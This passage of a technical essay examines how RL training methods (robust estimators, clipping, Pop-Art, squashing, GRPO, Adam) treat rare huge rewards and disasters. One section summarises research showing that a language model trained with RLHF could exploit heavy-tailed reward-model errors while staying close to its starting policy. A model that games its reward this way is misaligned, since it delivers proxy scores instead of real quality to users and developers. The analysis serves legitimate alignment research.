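The logarithm appears because someone who plays n times can expect to see prizes up to about n, and each of the log₂ n prize levels up to that size adds about 1 to the average.

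Convergence in probability means that large deviations become rarer but never stop. In about a million plays, where log₂ n is 20, there is a 6 per cent chance that a single prize adds 32 or more to the average, more than doubling the player's estimate. No amount of earlier data can rule this out. A learner in such an environment has no correct finite average to approach, so its estimate mainly reflects how long it has trained and whether it has been lucky.

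### Estimators that leave out the extremes

Statisticians have long known that one extreme sample can badly distort an average, and have designed estimators that prevent this. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) applies several of them to the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown reward distributions. The paper assumes that the mean of |X|^(1+a) is finite for some 0 < a ≤ 1, where X is the reward. If a = 1, the variance is finite; for smaller a it may be infinite, but the mean still exists.

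The simplest of these estimators is the truncated mean, which counts a reward as zero if it is too large. For the t-th sample and a finite variance, the limit is

√(u t / log(1/δ))

The designer must supply u, an upper bound on the average squared reward, and choose δ, the acceptable chance of error. The limit rises with the number of samples, so a reward that is too large to count early on may count later.

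In the jackpot example, the average squared reward is 100,000,000. With δ at 1 per cent, the limit reaches the jackpot's size of 10,000,000 only at about the 4.6 millionth try, and the estimator treats any jackpot before then as zero. The chance of having seen no jackpot also falls to 1 per cent at this point, because both calculations give N = log(1/δ)/p for any gamble of this kind. The truncated mean therefore ignores a rare payoff until the agent has made enough tries that it would almost certainly have seen one.

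The median-of-means estimator splits the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. With δ set to 1 per cent, the formula of Bubeck and colleagues gives 37 blocks. Ten million tries typically produce about ten jackpots and a plain average near 10. But ten jackpots fall in at most ten blocks, so at least 27 block averages are zero, and so is their median. The estimate typically stays at zero until about 26 million tries, compared with 693,000 for the plain average. This is consistent with the estimator's guarantee, which after ten million tries only places the estimate within about 95 of the true value.

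A third method, by the statistician Olivier Catoni, keeps every sample but lets a sample's influence grow only logarithmically with its distance from the estimate. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) lists among the method's drawbacks that the designer must know the variance and choose the confidence level in advance.

Researchers accept these drawbacks because the plain average can be badly wrong. If the variance is finite and they want an error bound that fails only once in a million times, the bound for the plain average is more than a hundred times as wide as the bound for the truncated mean. After 100,000 tries that happen to include a jackpot, the plain average is ten times too high, while the truncated mean is 0. Someone who trains an agent once and must use the result may reasonably prefer the truncated mean's error, but that error makes the agent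 ignore the jackpot and accept the disaster.

A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. Bubeck and colleagues show how poor the plain average can be with a gamble that pays 1/g with probability g² and otherwise nothing. With g = 0.001 and rewards measured in units of 10,000, this is the jackpot gamble. They then prove a minimum loss for any algorithm, using actions that differ only slightly in their chance of such a payoff. An agent needs many samples to tell these actions apart, however it processes the results, because the payoff almost never occurs.

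*No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) extends this work from bandits to full reinforcement learning. It shows that when the variance is infinite, learning the rewards eventually adds more regret (reward lost compared with the best policy) than learning how the environment moves between states. Its Heavy-Q-Learning algorithm treats a reward as zero if it is above a limit that rises with the number of visits to that state and action. This limit is lower than the one for bandits because it allows for errors across all states, actions and steps. In the jackpot example, with a run of ten million steps and δ at 1 per cent, the algorithm would discard every jackpot.

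The algorithm compensates for discarding huge payoffs by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the same example, the bonus would exceed 100 for both actions throughout the run, so the agent would keep trying both. The algorithm computes the bonus from u, the designer's bound on the rewards, so the possibility of a huge payoff still influences the agent through a number the designer chose. Heavy-DQN, Zhuang and Sui's neural network version, keeps the truncation but uses ordinary random exploration instead of the bonus. It therefore has nothing to replace the rewards it discards, although Zhuang and Sui report that their algorithms beat the standard ones in tests.

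*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar, later method that skips extreme losses and corrects for the resulting bias, even when an adversary chooses the losses. This method also requires knowing in advance how heavy the tails are. *Quantile of Means* (2026) relaxes that requirement and allows a finite but unknown variance. Its estimates are deliberately optimistic, which for losses means they tend to be too low.

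All of these methods come with proofs that the agent eventually does well. The proofs bound regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. An agent can satisfy such a bound and still ignore a one-in-a-million disaster for millions of tries, because the bound allows for that loss.

### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how rare, huge rewards could have far too much influence in reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas everything so far suggests that they have too little. In this method, developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. The reward model's score U is only a proxy for an answer's true quality V, and equals V plus an error X.

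Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. They hope that a model that stays close to its starting point cannot exploit the errors much.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the rewards are heavy-tailed, which they define as having a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For such a distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. To construct it, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the mean, since a share c/t of the rewards now exceeds t. The divergence is at most about

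(c/t) × log(1/q)

where q is the original probability of a reward above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

Suppose the original chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, and the new policy gets a reward above a million on one answer in 100,000. Here c is 10, so the mean rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the original chance were e⁻ˣ, a light tail, the same change would require a divergence of about 10, and a higher threshold would not reduce it.

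To extend this to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that each chosen token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Some policy then has an arbitrarily high average reward but is almost indistinguishable from the original model. If true quality is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, that policy's answers are on average no better than the original model's. This holds even if error and quality are not independent. A companion theorem shows that, for light tails, true quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. However, it assumes that error and quality are independent and that quality has no upper limit, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

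In the jackpot example, the environment fixes the chance of winning at one in a million, however often the agent wins. But training changes a language model's chance of producing a given answer, so if the model happens to produce even one answer with an absurdly high score, it may learn to produce that answer often.

Even so, the theorem only shows that such policies exist. In the numerical example above, the original model has a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of producing an answer worth more than a million, so training from samples would not find one directly. Training could still reach such answers in stages, if moderately overrated answers lead to more extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

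They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

But 16,000 samples have less than a 2 per cent chance of including a one-in-a-million text, so the test has the same problem as the learners. Kwa and colleagues recognised this, so they also used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring texts. The best one they found scored only about 2 points more than typical answers and was extremely improbable under Llama. Using it for 1 per cent of answers would raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is decent evidence against catastrophic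 exploitation of that one model by texts of that kind. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both reward models are now old and small, so the results reveal little about current systems.

### Measuring what training misses

An experiment could show how much of an agent's behaviour sampling explains. Researchers would plant a payoff in a training environment, vary its probability p and its size while keeping their product constant, and train many copies of the agent on each version. If only sampling matters, the share of copies that learn about the payoff should follow 1 − e^(−Np), whatever the payoff's size, where N is the number of times each copy tries the action that can produce it. If the payoff is a large loss, copies that avoid it without ever sampling it must have generalised from something else in their training. If copies sample the payoff and still choose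 wrongly, the fault lies in how the software handles large rewards or how quickly it forgets them.

For a system already in use, the total number of training steps is a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Developers would need to count how often the agent was in states close to the danger, because Cheng and Weare's result depends on those states. They could then compare that count with the planned scale of use. By the 3/N rule, 100,000 tries without a disaster are still consistent with a rate of up to 300 disasters in ten million uses.

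For reward models, the most useful data would be the highest scores that appear during training and how those scores change as the policy changes. Random samples from the starting policy cannot show this, because training gradually shifts the policy towards outputs the reward model overrates.

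## What clipping and normalisation do to the size of a reward

In the calculations so far, an agent that samples the jackpot learns from the full reward of 10,000,000. This reward then raises a value estimate by 100,000 in one step, or makes a policy choose the gamble permanently. Updates of this size can ruin what a neural network has already learned, so developers shrink large rewards, or the updates based on them, at several points between the environment and the agent's parameters. The earliest of these methods come from work on video games, and were meant to keep learning stable rather than to resist Pascalian offers.

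### Clipping rewards in Atari games

DQN, or deep Q-network, is a 2015 algorithm that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network. It learned to play a variety of Atari 2600 games with the same settings, although a point in Pong is worth 1 and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is worth up to 1,600. To handle this difference in scale, DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. It also clipped the temporal-difference errors to that range.

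Clipping can change which behaviour is best. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that the agent then maximises how often it scores, not how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 25 and a ghost worth at least 100 both count as 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer ghosts. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins that fall. After clipping, one pin is worth as much as ten, so any throw that knocks down a pin is optimal.

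In the jackpot example, clipping turns 10,000,000 into 1. The gamble is then worth 0.000001, compared with 1 for the sure reward, and more data will not change that ranking. In the disaster example, clipping also reduces the dangerous action's usual reward from 1.1 to 1, so it no longer exceeds the sure reward. The dangerous action is then worth 0.999998, which is two millionths less than the sure reward. This ranking depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer halves all the rewards before clipping, the ordinary ones become 0.5 and 0.55, clipping does not change them, and the dangerous action is worth more.

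Clipping the errors has a similar effect even if the rewards keep their full size. If the estimate for the gamble is 0 when the jackpot arrives, the error of 10,000,000 becomes 1, and with a step size of 0.01, the estimate rises by only 0.01. Over many tries, the estimate settles near 0.000001. The agent is in effect using another robust mean, like those in the work on heavy-tailed returns.

### Pop-Art

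Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art that does without clipping. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". For each new training target Y, the method first updates a running mean μ and a running mean of squares ν:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

The scale σ is √(ν − μ²). The network learns to predict the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ, and the program converts the network's output n back into a value estimate, σn + μ.

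On its own, a change in μ or σ would alter every estimate the network produces, including those for unrelated states. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer at the same time, where μ′ and σ′ are the new values:

w ← (σ/σ′)w

b ← (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

All the estimates are now what they were before, and only then does the network learn from the new target.

A large target increases σ before the network learns from it, so the normalised target always lies between −√((1 − β)/β) and √((1 − β)/β). With β = 0.0001, these limits are just inside ±100. If μ and σ are both 0.5 when the jackpot arrives, μ rises to about 1,000 and σ to about 100,000, so the normalised jackpot is about 100. A jackpot of ten trillion would also be normalised to about 100.

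The value estimate still reflects the jackpot's full size, because the program multiplies the output by σ. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that Pop-Art with plain gradient descent is equivalent to training the last layer on the full error and dividing the updates to all lower layers by σ². The last layer can therefore raise the estimate for the gamble as far as it would without normalisation. But the difference between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 has shrunk to about 0.00001 in normalised units. With β = 0.0001, σ takes about 230,000 more targets to return to around 1, and until then the lower layers learn very little from ordinary rewards.

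To test Pop-Art on rare, large targets, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to output the values of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023. Every thousandth example was 65,535. Because of these rare examples, plain gradient descent needed a small step size, and it hardly improved between them. Normalisation without the correction to the last layer allowed a step size ten times larger, but each rare example spoiled the predictions for the smaller numbers. Pop-Art used the larger step size without this problem. It worked best with β at about 0.3, which keeps normalised targets within about 1.5 of zero.

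The test mainly shows that Pop-Art protects ordinary learning from rare, very large values. One way the test is easier than the jackpot example is that the network could learn to recognise the rare number by its input pattern, sixteen ones in a row. The gamble looks the same whether it is about to pay 10,000,000 or nothing.

Pop-Art made update sizes much more uniform across Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the gradient in each of 57 games. For 95 per cent of games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 games, and it learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large reward, whereas the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more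 in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute such results partly to a discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents short-sighted.

The advantage was larger when one agent had to learn all 57 games at once. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) compared an agent called IMPALA with a version that kept separate Pop-Art statistics for each game. The scores below are medians across the games, on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is human play.

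| Agent | With reward clipping | Without reward clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

But this version also divides the policy gradient by σ, and no later step undoes this for the policy by multiplying by σ. If μ and σ are 0.5, the sure reward counts as 1, a losing gamble as −1 and the jackpot as about 100. One jackpot in a million gambles cannot offset nearly a million losses, so the policy learns to refuse the gamble, however long it trains.

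In a more recent experiment, Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied all rewards by a constant in Catch, a small game in which the agent catches a ball with a paddle. Luo trained A2C, a standard policy gradient method with a value baseline, with and without Pop-Art. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, plain A2C scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but 0.002 with rewards a thousand times larger. With Pop-Art, it scored 0.975 with ordinary rewards and 0.996 with the larger ones. When rewards were a thousand times smaller, both versions stayed near 0. So normalisation helps when all rewards are too large, but this experiment did not include a rare reward much larger than the rest.

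### When the divisor depends on the jackpot

Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change which action is best, but problems arise when the jackpot itself increases that number. The appendix to van Hasselt and colleagues' paper describes an alternative that avoids this by choosing the scale so that a fixed share of targets, such as 99 per cent, falls between −1 and 1. A one-in-a-million payoff barely affects that scale, so the jackpot would reach the network at nearly its full size and cause the instability that Pop-Art prevents.

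*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) divides each temporal-difference error by a scale based on all the rewards and returns the agent has seen. In the jackpot example, this scale is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 10,000 for an agent that always gambles. With enough data the scale hardly changes, so dividing by it acts like using a smaller step size, and the estimate still centres on 10.

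However, Schaul and colleagues found that the scale must include a reward much larger than all earlier ones before the agent learns from it, or the update could be enormous. Their software therefore also computes a scale from the current batch of data and uses it if it is larger than the usual one. If the jackpot arrives in a batch of 64 gambles, the batch's scale is about 1.24 million, or 124 times the usual one. The agent then learns from the jackpot as if it were about 80,000, and the estimate for the gamble settles near 0.08 instead of 10. The agent would therefore refuse the gamble permanently, although the precaution was meant for a brief early stage of training.

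### Squashing the values

Pohlen and colleagues wanted to keep large rewards distinguishable without using their full size. Their network learns squashed values, using the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

with ε = 0.01. For each update, the program converts the squashed estimate for the next state back to the ordinary scale, adds the reward, and squashes the result:

target = h(r + γh⁻¹(Q(next state)))

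Here Q is the network's squashed estimate for the best next action. In Bowling, knocking down ten pins still scores more than knocking down one. By 2021, several leading Atari agents used the method instead of Pop-Art.

The method changes some choices when outcomes are random, because the network averages values after squashing them. A sure reward of 1 is squashed to h(1) = 0.42. A jackpot of 10,000,000 is squashed to h(10,000,000) = 103,161, which contributes 0.10 to the average at odds of one in a million. Converted back to the ordinary scale, the gamble appears to be worth about 0.21, although its true value is 10. The agent prefers the sure reward even with unlimited data.

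The proof of optimality in Pohlen and colleagues' paper doesn't cover this case, because it requires either that h only multiplies by a constant or that every action in every state has only one possible outcome. If each action has one outcome, there is nothing to average, and squashing preserves the order of the outcomes. For random environments, the paper shows that the values converge under certain assumptions, but the resulting policy need not be optimal. The agent beat the average human in 40 of 42 Atari games, but these games contain little randomness, so the results provide little evidence about how it handles gambles.

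The disaster example depends heavily on ε. With ε = 0.01, the dangerous action scores 0.36 and the sure reward 0.42, so the agent chooses the sure reward. This agent refuses the jackpot gamble and also avoids the disaster, which only the worst-case objective achieved earlier. Disco103, the update rule that Luo studied, uses the same function with ε = 0.001. The dangerous action then scores 0.44 and the sure reward 0.42, so the agent risks the disaster. Pohlen and colleagues included the term εz to keep the inverse of h from becoming too steep, but it also determines how much an enormous loss affects the agent's choice.

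Their training loss further reduces the disaster's effect on the estimate. It treats errors above 1 much as DQN's error clipping does, so a huge error changes the estimate no more than an error of 1. The disaster then lowers the squashed estimate by only about 0.000001, and the agent takes the dangerous action even with ε = 0.01.

DreamerV3, an agent from 2023 that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, compresses large numbers more strongly. Its function is

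symlog(z) = sign(z) ln(|z| + 1)

which turns 10,000,000 into 16.1. DreamerV3 combines this with a two-hot encoding, which represents a number as weights on the two nearest points of a fixed grid. For example, 6.3 becomes a weight of 0.7 on 6 and 0.3 on 7. The network learns these weights as if they were probabilities, and its prediction is the weighted average of the grid points.

Whether this preserves the mean depends on the order of the steps. Luo shows for Disco103 that two-hot encoding exactly preserves the average of the squashed targets, as long as they stay within the grid. But if the program squashes first and then converts the average back, as the first version of DreamerV3 did for its value estimates, it loses the mean of the original rewards. A later version instead spaces the grid points exponentially along the ordinary scale and encodes the unsquashed target. The average of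 the grid points is then the ordinary mean, so the correct value of the jackpot gamble is 10 again.

With unlimited data, the methods lead to these choices:

| What the agent averages | Jackpot example | Disaster example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards clipped to ±1 | Sure reward | Sure reward, by two millionths |
| Values squashed with ε = 0.01 | Sure reward | Sure reward |
| The same, with large errors capped | Sure reward | Dangerous action |
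| Values squashed with ε = 0.001 | Sure reward | Dangerous action |
| Values squashed with symlog | Sure reward | Dangerous action |
| Unsquashed values on an exponential grid | Gamble | Sure reward |

### Splitting a reward into bounded parts

In some tasks, rewards grow as the agent succeeds. For example, an investor who starts with little money can only make large profits after making small ones. In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) argue that the large rewards in such tasks can prevent the agent from learning the early stages that lead to them.

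Pop-Art and squashing were tested on two modified Atari games. In Ponglantis, the agent plays Pong until it scores 10 points and then switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about a thousand times larger. In Exponential Pong, each point the agent scores doubles later rewards, up to a factor of about a million. Pop-Art made little progress beyond the Pong stage of Ponglantis, probably because the Atlantis rewards raise σ so much that the normalised Pong rewards become tiny. Squashing did somewhat better in Ponglantis, but both methods essentially failed in Exponential Pong.

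Dann and Thangarajah's method, Spectral DQN, divides each reward among buckets of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and records how full each bucket is. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and 87.5 per cent of the third, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). The network learns the expected return for each bucket separately, from targets between −1 and 1 at each step. Multiplying these returns by the bucket widths and adding the results gives the full expected return. The method made considerable progress in both games.

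For the jackpot, 24 buckets are enough. The payoff fills the first 23 and about 19 per cent of the last. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, they converge to the right total, 10, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But a neural network would have to be extremely precise. The last bucket is 8,388,608 wide, so an error of one millionth in that output changes the estimated value of the gamble by more than 8.

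### Group normalisation in language models

GRPO, the method that compares a group of answers to the same prompt, usually divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, give the advantage of an answer with reward rᵢ as

(rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose one answer in a group of G receives a reward R and all the others receive 0. Then

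mean = R/G

standard deviation = √(R²/G − R²/G²) = R√(G − 1)/G

advantage = (R − R/G) / (R√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

When only one answer in a group has a nonzero reward, R, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels R. In a group of 16, the successful answer has an advantage of 3.87 whether its reward was 1 or 10,000,000, and each of the others has −0.26. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of the group size G when computing the standard deviation, which changes 3.87 to 3.75. If R is negative, the signs reverse, so the penalised answer has an advantage of −3.87 however large the penalty is.

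Suppose a model can choose either the sure reward or the gamble, and 8 of the 16 answers in a group choose each. If no gamble wins, the sure answers have an advantage of 1 and the gambles have an advantage of −1. A gamble wins in only about one in 125,000 groups, where its advantage is 3.87, so the model learns to take the sure reward.

In the disaster example, the usual rewards are 1 and 1.1. Their standard deviation is 0.05, so the dangerous answers have an advantage of 1 and the sure ones −1. Normalisation has magnified a difference of 0.1 in reward into a difference of 2 in advantage. A disaster has an advantage of −3.87, but it occurs in only about one in 125,000 groups, which is far too rare to offset the dangerous answers' usual advantage. The model therefore learns to take the dangerous action even if it samples thousands of disasters.

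Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, leaves out the division. In a group of 16, the jackpot then has an advantage of 10,000,000 × 15/16 = 9,375,000. On average, each option's advantage is 15/16 of its true advantage over the policy's average. The expected update favours the gamble in the jackpot example and the sure reward in the disaster example, as it should for an agent that maximises expected reward. The updates are as noisy as those of a plain policy gradient, and any limits applied later in the software still hold.

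Standard GRPO has one such limit, inherited from an older method called PPO. Both methods reuse each batch of answers for several updates, and both stop rewarding further increases in an answer's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, often 20 per cent. This limits how much later updates on the same batch can add, but it doesn't shrink the first update after an enormous reward.

Huang and colleagues go further and drop a sample's gradient if its advantage, multiplied by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, is larger than 2 or 3 in size, depending on the model. In their experiments, GRPO used groups of four or eight answers, so a lone success had an advantage of 1.73 or 2.65 and initially stayed within the limit. In a group of 16 with a limit of 3, however, a lone success would exceed the limit at once, and the model would learn nothing from it. Their method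 improved accuracy on mathematics tests by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points over GRPO. This is some evidence that discarding extreme samples helps with such tasks, where an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong and no reward is enormous.

### Limits in the optimiser

Even if the full reward reaches the gradient, the optimiser may not use its full size. Many training programs shorten any gradient that exceeds a set length, without changing its direction. In Luo's experiments, the limit was 0.5 for A2C and PPO and 10 for DQN.

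For the earlier policy with one parameter θ, limiting the size of each push to 0.5 cuts the jackpot's push from 5,000,000 to 0.5, the same size as the push from a sure reward. Since the policy draws a million sure rewards for every jackpot, the average push reverses direction and the policy learns to refuse the gamble.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, has a limit built into its formula. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With the usual settings, these are

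m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

and the parameter moves by the learning rate times m/√v. Early in training, a correction compensates for the fact that both averages start at zero. Because of this correction, the very first update is about one learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If a spike arrives after a long run of gradients close to zero, the step is larger:

0.1g / √(0.001g²) = 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2

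The parameter first moves by about 3.2 learning rates, whether the jackpot was ten million or ten trillion. The spike stays in m for a while, so later steps continue in the same direction and bring the total to about 32 learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.0003, this is about 0.01, whereas the unprotected policy shifted by 500,000 with a step size of 0.1.

The spike also stays in v, where it fades much more slowly. In the example with θ, √v would take about 24,000 updates to return to around 1, and ordinary rewards would have little effect for most of that time. Shortening the gradient before passing it to Adam prevents this.

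These limits stop a single reward from destroying a policy, but they don't replace normalisation. Luo's plain A2C failed when rewards were a thousand times larger, despite its gradient limit. In van Hasselt and colleagues' test with binary numbers, RMSprop, which scales updates similarly to Adam, performed much like plain gradient descent.

### How far this resembles bounded utility

Reward clipping resembles a ceiling on utility, which was one of the proposed defences against Pascal's mugger. An agent with clipped rewards maximises an average in which no single reward counts for more than 1. The objection to ceilings also applies to clipping. In Bowling, an agent that has hit one pin gains nothing by hitting the other nine. But clipping limits each reward, not the whole return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, so a mugger who promised a reward at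 every step could offer a hundred times as much as one who promised a single reward.

Squashing sets no upper limit on a reward. With ε = 0.01, an agent that averages squashed values would accept the gamble if the jackpot were about 42 million instead of 10 million. With symlog, the jackpot would need about 300,000 digits. A mugger can easily describe such a number, but the standard formats for storing rewards cannot hold it.

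Group normalisation and optimiser limits resemble bounded utility less closely. In the disaster example, GRPO would give the dangerous answers the same advantage of 1 if they earned rewards of 1.001 instead of 1.1, because it scales each reward relative to the others in its group. A fixed utility function could do this only if it ignored such differences altogether. Capping the agent's utility at 1,000 would also leave ordinary choices much as they were, whereas GRPO rescales the rewards for those choices too.

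These methods also limit the size of each update but not the total influence of an outcome. DQN and its successors store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, and some versions select surprising events more often. A stored experience with an enormous reward could therefore affect the agent many times, even though each update is small. Giving frequently selected events less weight could correct for this.

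A bounded utility function would also guide every later decision, including those about payoffs the agent had never encountered. Clipping and normalisation affect only what the agent learns during training, so they don't give a trained model a rule for limiting how much it values a prize it reads about.

Clipping and normalisation are a reason to think that agents that learn from samples resist rare, enormous rewards, because even a sampled jackpot may not change the policy. They are also a reason to think these agents are blind to rare disasters, since many of these methods shrink a disaster just as much as a jackpot. Which effect dominates depends on details that designers chose for other reasons, such as ε, the batch size or the units of reward.

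### Testing a current training pipeline

Developers could test whether a language model's training software responds to the size of a reward by fixing a group of answers and varying the reward for one of them from 1 to 10,000,000. For each value, they would record the advantage, the gradient before and after any clipping, and the change in the answer's probability after the optimiser's step. If the probability changes by the same amount each time, the reward's size has no effect, and the records would show at which stage it was lost.

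This test covers only one update, so a longer experiment would also be useful, and it wouldn't need one-in-a-million events. A model could choose repeatedly between a sure reward of 1 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000, which is worth 10 on average. With groups of 16 split evenly between the options, about one group in 13 would contain a win, so a lack of samples could not explain a refusal to gamble. Standard GRPO should still learn to take the sure reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, the model should learn to gamble, unless a limit on the gradient or the optimiser prevents it. Changing the gamble to a usual reward of 1.1 and a rare loss of 1,000 would show whether the pipeline makes a model accept disasters it has sampled many times.

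## Whether the agent ever finds the payoff and keeps trying for it

Clipping and normalisation matter only once a large reward has arrived. In the earlier calculations of how often that happens, the agent always took the gamble. A real agent chooses how often to take it, and early losses make it less likely to try again. If it stops after ten tries, it has almost no chance of seeing a one-in-a-million payoff, however long training continues.

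### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner that repeats what has worked will drop an option that starts badly, so it never collects the results that would correct its low estimate of that option. It tries an option that starts well more often, and the additional results tend to reveal any overestimate.

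*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even if the learner samples a disappointing option less instead of abandoning it. In one example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Its final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up below zero. Ten further draws bring an initial average of 1 down to an expected 1/6, while one further draw brings an initial average of −1 up to only an expected −2/3. Denrell proves that, for any distribution of payoffs, the final average is too low in expectation whenever a better start leads to more draws. A constant step size doesn't remove the bias.

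This changes the earlier result that estimates of the jackpot gamble are correct when averaged over many runs. Suppose each agent gambles 100,000 times, and only those that have won at least once continue to a million. About 90 per cent of the agents stop with an estimate of 0. Further tries lower the winners' overestimates, but the other agents' estimates stay at 0, so the average across all agents is about 1.9 instead of 10.

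A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, stops gambling much sooner. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 2 for both actions in the jackpot example and uses a step size of 0.1. Each losing gamble cuts the gamble's estimate by a tenth, so after seven losses it is 0.96. The estimate for the sure reward falls toward 1 but never below it, so the agent never gambles again. It had a seven-in-a-million chance of winning in those seven tries.

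With a step size of 0.001, the agent would gamble 693 times before giving up. Denrell and March found that slower adaptation weakens the bias but also makes learners persist with options that really are poor. If the gamble had no jackpot, the slower learner would miss out on 693 sure rewards instead of seven before it stopped gambling.

Occasional random choices keep the agent trying the gamble, but only rarely. An agent that picks at random between the two actions 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise takes the sure reward, gambles about once every 200 steps and can expect its first jackpot after about 200 million steps. If it keeps a true average of its returns, it will probably then switch to the gamble. If it uses a constant step size of 0.01 instead, it gambles about 1,150 more times, almost certainly loses every time, and returns to the sure reward. Designers often reduce random choices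 as training proceeds. If the probability of a random choice at step t is 1/t, the agent makes only about ten random gambles in a billion steps.

### Gains and losses

In the disaster example, the greedy learner receives 1.1 from the dangerous action and keeps taking it until the first loss, which comes after a million tries on average. By then, it has gained about 100,000 in extra reward, and the disaster takes away a hundred times as much. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops to about −1,000,000, and the agent never takes the action again.

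| Greedy learner, step size 0.1 | Jackpot example | Disaster example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual result of the risky action | 0, worse than the sure reward | 1.1, better than the sure reward |
| Tries before the learner drops it | 7, unless it wins | About 1,000,000 on average |
| Error before the learner drops it | Soon undervalues the gamble | Overvalues the dangerous action |
| What happens afterwards | The error remains | The learner avoids further disasters |

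The learner therefore corrects its mistake about the disaster once the disaster happens, but it never corrects its mistake about the jackpot. This somewhat supports the view that learners eventually become cautious, though the learner has to lose 10,000,000 first.

Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) develops a general theory of this asymmetry. A risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same mean and a symmetric distribution, even if it learns optimally. But if the uncertain option has occasional large losses, as the dangerous action does, the learner can become risk-seeking. In the model, learners also take more risks if they can see what the option they rejected would have yielded. An agent that could watch other players gamble could therefore discover the jackpot without gambling itself.

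Permanent avoidance can also be a mistake. If the disaster happened only once in a billion tries, the dangerous action would be worth 1.09 on average, and the agent should take it. A greedy learner that met an early disaster would still avoid it.

Random exploration would correct that mistake, but it also leads an agent back to actions it was right to avoid. An agent with a step size of 0.01 that chooses at random 1 per cent of the time tries the dangerous action once every 200 steps while avoiding it. After a disaster, it needs 1,375 harmless results to bring its estimate back above 1, which takes about 275,000 steps. It then resumes the dangerous action until the next disaster, and over a long run it takes that action almost four-fifths of the time.

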